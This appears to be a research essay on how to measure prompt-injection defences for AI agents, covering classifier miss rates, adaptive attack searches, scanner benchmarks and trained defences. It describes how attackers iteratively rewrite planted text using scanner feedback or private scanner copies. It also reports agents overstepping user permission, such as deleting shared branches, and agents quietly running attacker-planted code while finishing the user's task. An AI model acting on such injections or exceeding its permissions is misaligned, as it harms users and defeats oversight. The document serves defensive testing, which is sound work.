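In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions. These were *overeager* actions, in which Claude tried to help and went further than the user had allowed. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" may not want it to delete the copies on a shared server. The 17% is therefore not the share of prompt injections that get through. With about nine misses in 52, the 95% Wilson interval is 9% to 30%.

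In most of these misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, and hostile text played little part. A request to "clean up the PR" does not clearly approve overwriting the project's history, but it sounds close enough to cause a mistake. An injected command to send secrets to a stranger usually has no such apparent consent behind it, so the miss rate for injections could be quite different.

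Anthropic published other miss rates in the same March post and in August, and they measure different things too:

| What the classifier reviewed | Sample | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from a study of human approval | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Not given | 12%, then 7% after improvements |

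In the study of human approval, paid testers each got one dangerous command among their normal permission requests, and they approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. A classifier that misses 11% is therefore a large improvement on people clicking through prompts, regardless of how well it stops injections. The last row comes from a project with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic.

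In every row, the classifier is given a dangerous action to check. An injection leads to such an action only if the model obeys it, so the attack success rate is the rate at which the model proposes the attacker's action multiplied by the classifier's miss rate. In the Trajectory Labs test, the models obeyed about two attacks in 2,160 without auto mode. If the same two had reached a classifier that misses 17% of injections, it would have had a 69% chance of stopping both. The result of zero successful attacks therefore doesn't show whether the classifier is perfect or misses 17% of injections.

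### A successful attack outside the 72 scenarios

Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that on August 26, 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported successful attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode. According to Crosley, the attacks worked in three or four of five runs, in a scenario outside the set of 72.

Anthropic says auto mode reduces risk for most users but can't eliminate it, because the mode relies on classifiers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. When it launched auto mode in March, Anthropic also warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or the classifier had too little context about the user's environment.

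The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Three successes in five runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 23% to 88%, far above any of the bounds for the Trajectory Labs test, but this is the success rate within one scenario that a researcher had found to be vulnerable. Trajectory Labs measured an average over 72 scenarios. If 1% of all scenarios were as vulnerable as Rehberger's, a random set of 72 would have a 48% chance of containing none of them, while an attacker who tried 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

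## Attackers who revise their text after each failure

Trajectory Labs prepared its attacks in advance, against an older model. An attacker who sees a text fail can rewrite it and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences, including four scanners, against attackers who do this. The original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success near zero, but the new attacks raised it above 90% for most of them.

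### The parts of an adaptive test

For the scanners, Nasr and colleagues used an automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. One language model wrote new versions of the planted text after reading a selection of earlier attempts and their results. A second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because a bare pass or fail would have left the search guessing at random. Anyone who repeats such a test has to settle five things:

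- *Access* is what the attacker knows beforehand. It can range from the full weights of the model and scanner to nothing but their outputs. The search used no weights.
- *Feedback* is what the attacker learns from each attempt. Here it included the agent's output, the scanner's verdict and the scanner's confidence score.
- The *query budget* is the largest number of attempts per scenario, in this case 800.
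- The *stopping rule* says when the search ends, usually at the first success or when the budget runs out.
- The *check of success* decides whether an attack really worked, and it has to be separate from the rating that guides the search.

The last point matters more here than in a fixed test, because a search also finds the scorer's mistakes. In another of the team's experiments, the attacker learned to earn high ratings by repeating a string many times, so the ratings were little evidence about the defence. The team therefore checked successful attacks by hand. Even rare errors add up over a long search. If a scorer wrongly records one in 1,000 failed attempts as a success, and the errors are independent, a scenario in which all 800 attempts fail still has a 55% chance of counting as broken.

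An attacker's knowledge of the defence can also change the result. MELON, the defence that reruns the agent with the user's task masked, let through 76% of attacks on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants raised attack success by up to 50–60% after reading the code of MELON and two other defences.

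### Four scanners against a search

The table shows results for two of the study's four models. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard attack, and the last column for each model shows the share of AgentDojo's tasks that the agent completed.

| Scanner | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Search | Tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | Search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
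| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of the search's attacks succeeded when there was no scanner. The search succeeded 90% to 94% of the time against three of the scanners and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

PIGuard's false alarms make its result look better than it is. With PIGuard on, the agent completed only about half as many tasks as without it. A scanner that blocks so much harmless text will stop some attacks by accident, although Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the scanners would keep their small gains at a false-alarm rate that users would accept. Liu's results support this doubt, since PIGuard caught only 2.1% of fixed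 AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. A fair comparison would set every scanner to the same false-alarm rate before the search for successful attacks begins.

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a scanner, and this floor effect hid any benefit from the scanners. The search raised the attack success rate without a scanner to 75%, which made PIGuard's reduction of 26 points visible. The rate with Protect AI was higher, at 81%, but that doesn't mean the scanner helped the attacker. The team left out attacks that Protect AI made impossible by deleting the secret the attacker wanted, and it ran only one search per scenario.

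The team also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked agents for $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But the contest's success rates are hard to use for judging scanners. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, more submissions worked with Prompt Guard (23.8%) than without a scanner (9.3%). The contest rewarded the shortest working text, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions, and the success rate depends partly on how long they kept doing so.

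### What success after 64 attempts means

BrowseSafe-Adapt applies the same idea to the web pages of BrowseSafe++. Each case starts with an injection from the benchmark, a user's task and a fixed goal for the attacker. A program checks the agent's answer and the sandbox's state against that goal. After a failure, one model works out why the attack failed and another revises the injection. It can change the wording, format and position of the planted text, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The search stops at the first success or after 64 attempts.

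Zhang and colleagues ran it on 1,024 tasks for each of seven agents:

| Agent's model | Original injection, one attempt | Most that 64 plain repeats could give | Revised, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
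| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.41% |

The first and last columns measure different things. If one attempt works with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If *p* is 2%, an attacker who makes 64 attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once, even without learning anything from the failures. A product with a 2% attack success rate on a single attempt may therefore be no safer than one with a 73% rate after 64 attempts.

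The third column applies this formula to each model's average single-attempt rate. The result is an upper limit on what repetition alone could achieve, because successes cluster in certain tasks, and repeating an attack on a task where it has already succeeded adds nothing. Kimi K2 and GPT-5.5 ended far above their limits, so revising the text clearly helped against them. GPT-5.5's limit rests on only five successes, but even using the top of the Wilson interval for its single-attempt rate would raise the limit only to about 52%. Sonnet 5 ended far below its limit, so these figures can't show whether revising the text helped against it or the attacker just benefited from having 64 tries.

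Plain repetition is therefore the right comparison for measuring the value of feedback. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) made this comparison for jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user. In early tests with ten turns, an attacker that learned from its failures did no better than ten independent repeats of its first turn. *CoER* (2026) instead removed all feedback while keeping the budget fixed at no more than three injections. This lowered a trained attacker's success rate by about nine percentage points, to 29.6% of 1,187 cases.

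The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. When the attacker only had to change the agent's answer, attacks succeeded on 40.57% of tasks with Sonnet 5 and 81.43% with GPT-5.5. When the attack had to change something in the sandbox, such as a file or a message, the rates were 7.90% and 28.52%.

### A scanner inside the attacker's loop

The most useful experiment for judging a scanner is a second run with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in which BrowseSafe-Guard, the small scanner trained on BrowseSafe++ pages, checked each page before the agent read it. If the scanner flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked and continued the task. The attacker ran a new search against the protected agent, with the same tasks, search procedure and success checks as before.

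| Attempts allowed | Success without scanner | Success with scanner | Reduction | Share of successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% | 2.6 points | 66% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | 18.6 points | 24% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | 9.4 points | 10% |

The reduction after 64 attempts is too large to be noise, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 12 points. But the scanner's value depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. It stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded when the attacker had one attempt, and a tenth when the attacker had 64. A tester who reported only one of these rows could make the scanner look good or nearly useless.

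The detection rate overstates the scanner's protection even on the first attempt. The scanner blocked 94.53% of pages with the original injections, but successful attacks fell by only 66%, from 41 to 14. The 66% figure is imprecise because there were so few successful attacks.

Of the 862 attacks that eventually beat the protected agent, 848 used pages that the scanner had let through. The other 14 succeeded even though the scanner blocked the page. Some of those aimed to disrupt the user's task, which blocking a page can also do. The scanner also flagged 6.93% of clean pages and lowered the completion rate for clean tasks from 97.85% to 91.21%. That is a serious drawback if most users never meet an attacker willing to try 64 times.

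### Attacks tuned against the model alone

The scanner would probably have looked more effective than it is if Zhang and colleagues had saved effort by collecting the attacks that beat the unprotected agent and replaying them with the scanner on. A search against the model alone keeps any text that works on the model and doesn't select for wording that the scanner misses.

Log-only runs have the same weakness when the attacker is adaptive. The search stops once the model obeys, so the log records the scanner's verdict on a text that the attacker never tried to get past the scanner. In the formula A(1 − s), the share of working attacks flagged, *s*, is constant only for a fixed set of attacks. It falls as the attacker learns what the scanner flags. Testers therefore need a separate search for each condition. Replaying the first search's successes with the scanner on is still a useful extra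 run, because it shows how much the attacker gains from adapting to the scanner.

An attacker who revises a text only to get past the scanner may end up with an instruction too mild to work on the model. To account for this, Biswas ran a small adaptive test that took five wordings of each injection, kept the one the scanner scored lowest, and counted it only if it still worked when run on a model. Shire and Kim state that the attacker in PIDS-Bench gets no feedback and never adapts, so the benchmark's detection rates apply only to fixed attacks.

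A November 2026 study from Google DeepMind, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tests models on their own against a much stronger attacker. Sixteen agents in eight teams search for a working injection, share notes and look at one another's best attempts. Each agent gets 20 attempts, for a total of 320. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal is a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. This separates a model's resistance to planted instructions from its reluctance to do damage. An attack succeeds only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

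These are the shares of scenarios that each model resisted when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon:

| Model attacked | Resisted at 150 attempts | Resisted at full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

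Attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13 scenarios, and in 34 when the budget roughly doubled, with no sign of levelling off. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts, but a tester can't assume that another attacker's will do the same.

The attacker's ability mattered as much as its budget. When the attacking agents ran on any of three Gemini Flash models instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in all 100 scenarios at 150 attempts. A team that tested only with those attackers would have found no weakness. More feedback also helped the weaker attackers. Letting agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash read the target's reasoning cut Gemini 4 Argon's resistance from 100% to 92%.

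These runs had Google's defences outside the model switched off, so they don't test a scanner. In a smaller run with those defences on, the swarm broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. There was no matching run with the defences off, so this result doesn't show how much they helped.

### Successful attacks that leave the task done

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, used adaptive attacks to train a model as well as to test it. (This is Sizhe Chen, not Yuetian Chen of BrowseSafe++.) For each training example, a search of 240 attempts looked for the injection most likely to hijack a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer each attacked prompt as the original model would have answered the clean one. They compared it with the untrained model and with one trained by Meta SecAlign, an older method that uses weak fixed attacks:

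| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed AgentDojo attack | Search, up to 800 attempts | Mean attempts per success | Mean cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 26.9% | 81.3% | 26 | $0.88 |
| Meta SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% | 109 | $5.92 |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% | 227 | $34.90 |

Meta SecAlign blocked the fixed attack almost completely. It lowered the search's success rate by only 2.5 points, but each success took about four times as many attempts. A defence can therefore slow an attacker down without changing the final success rate much, so a test should report both the success rate and the number of attempts. The means for SecPO come from only seven successful attacks and leave out the scenarios where the search failed.

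Success rates from different searches don't belong in one ranking. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 11.3% of scenarios with up to 800 attempts in this test, but on 65.23% of tasks with up to 64 attempts in BrowseSafe-Adapt. The two tests used different tasks, attackers and definitions of success.

Chen and colleagues' trained model followed 140 of 1,838 injections in DTaP-Bench, a collection of fixed attacks, and still completed the user's task in 75 of those runs. In one case, it repaired a Python environment as the user asked, but also wrote and ran insecure code that a planted README listed as a requirement. BrowseSafe-Adapt found a higher share, with the agent that had a scanner finishing the user's task in 182 of the 194 cases where an attack changed something in the sandbox.

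When an agent completes the user's task but also carries out the attacker's goal, a user who checks only whether the task is done has no reason to suspect anything. Testers therefore need to check separately whether the attacker's goal was met, even when the user's task succeeds.

A simple text match can misjudge whether an attack succeeded. One of Chen and colleagues' other benchmarks counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears anywhere in the answer, even inside another word, so "indicate" counts as "cat". In 1,024 outputs that people checked, this rule produced 67 false successes. Also requiring nine out of nine votes from three language models produced no false successes and no missed ones.

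### Do real attackers get this much feedback?

These searches give the attacker advantages that many real attackers lack. Someone who plants text in a public issue usually doesn't know what the user will ask, can't read the scanner's score and may never find out why an attack failed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker's job is easier because the attacker knows the user's request and the surrounding data. Nasr and colleagues deliberately consider only whether a defence can be broken, not how hard that is. Repeated attempts on a live system are also risky, because each flag gives the defender a chance to notice the attack and remove its source. A success rate after 800 unnoticed attempts therefore poorly predicts how often a team's agents will be hijacked.

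An attacker can practise without involving the victim. Protect AI, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are free to download, so an attacker can get unlimited scores from a private copy. They can also buy access to the commercial model and coding tool the victim uses, test text there and publish only what works. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the cheaper version of their search at under $200 for all 80 AgentDojo scenarios, even if every attempt fails. The text may still fail in the victim's setup, as most attacks did when INFUSE tried them on other coding tools, but the attacker can plant it in many places.

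Fixed tests understate the risk more when an attacker has a reason to persist. Replaying old injections on GPT-5.5 suggests a risk of about one in 200, while an attacker with 64 attempts succeeded on about two thirds of the same tasks. For a team whose agents read random web pages, the success rate on the first attempt may still be the most relevant figure, since the 43 hidden attacks found on GitHub were texts that someone had posted and left there. A team whose agents hold valuable credentials should give more weight to the results of later attempts.

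A tester can serve both teams by publishing attack success after 1, 8, 64 and more attempts, with the scanner on and off. Recording how many flags the scanner raised before the first success would also help. If an attack needs 17 attempts and the scanner flags ten of them, a defender who reads the alerts might stop it in time. The defender won't have that chance if the scanner silently drops the text or the attacker rehearsed on a private copy.
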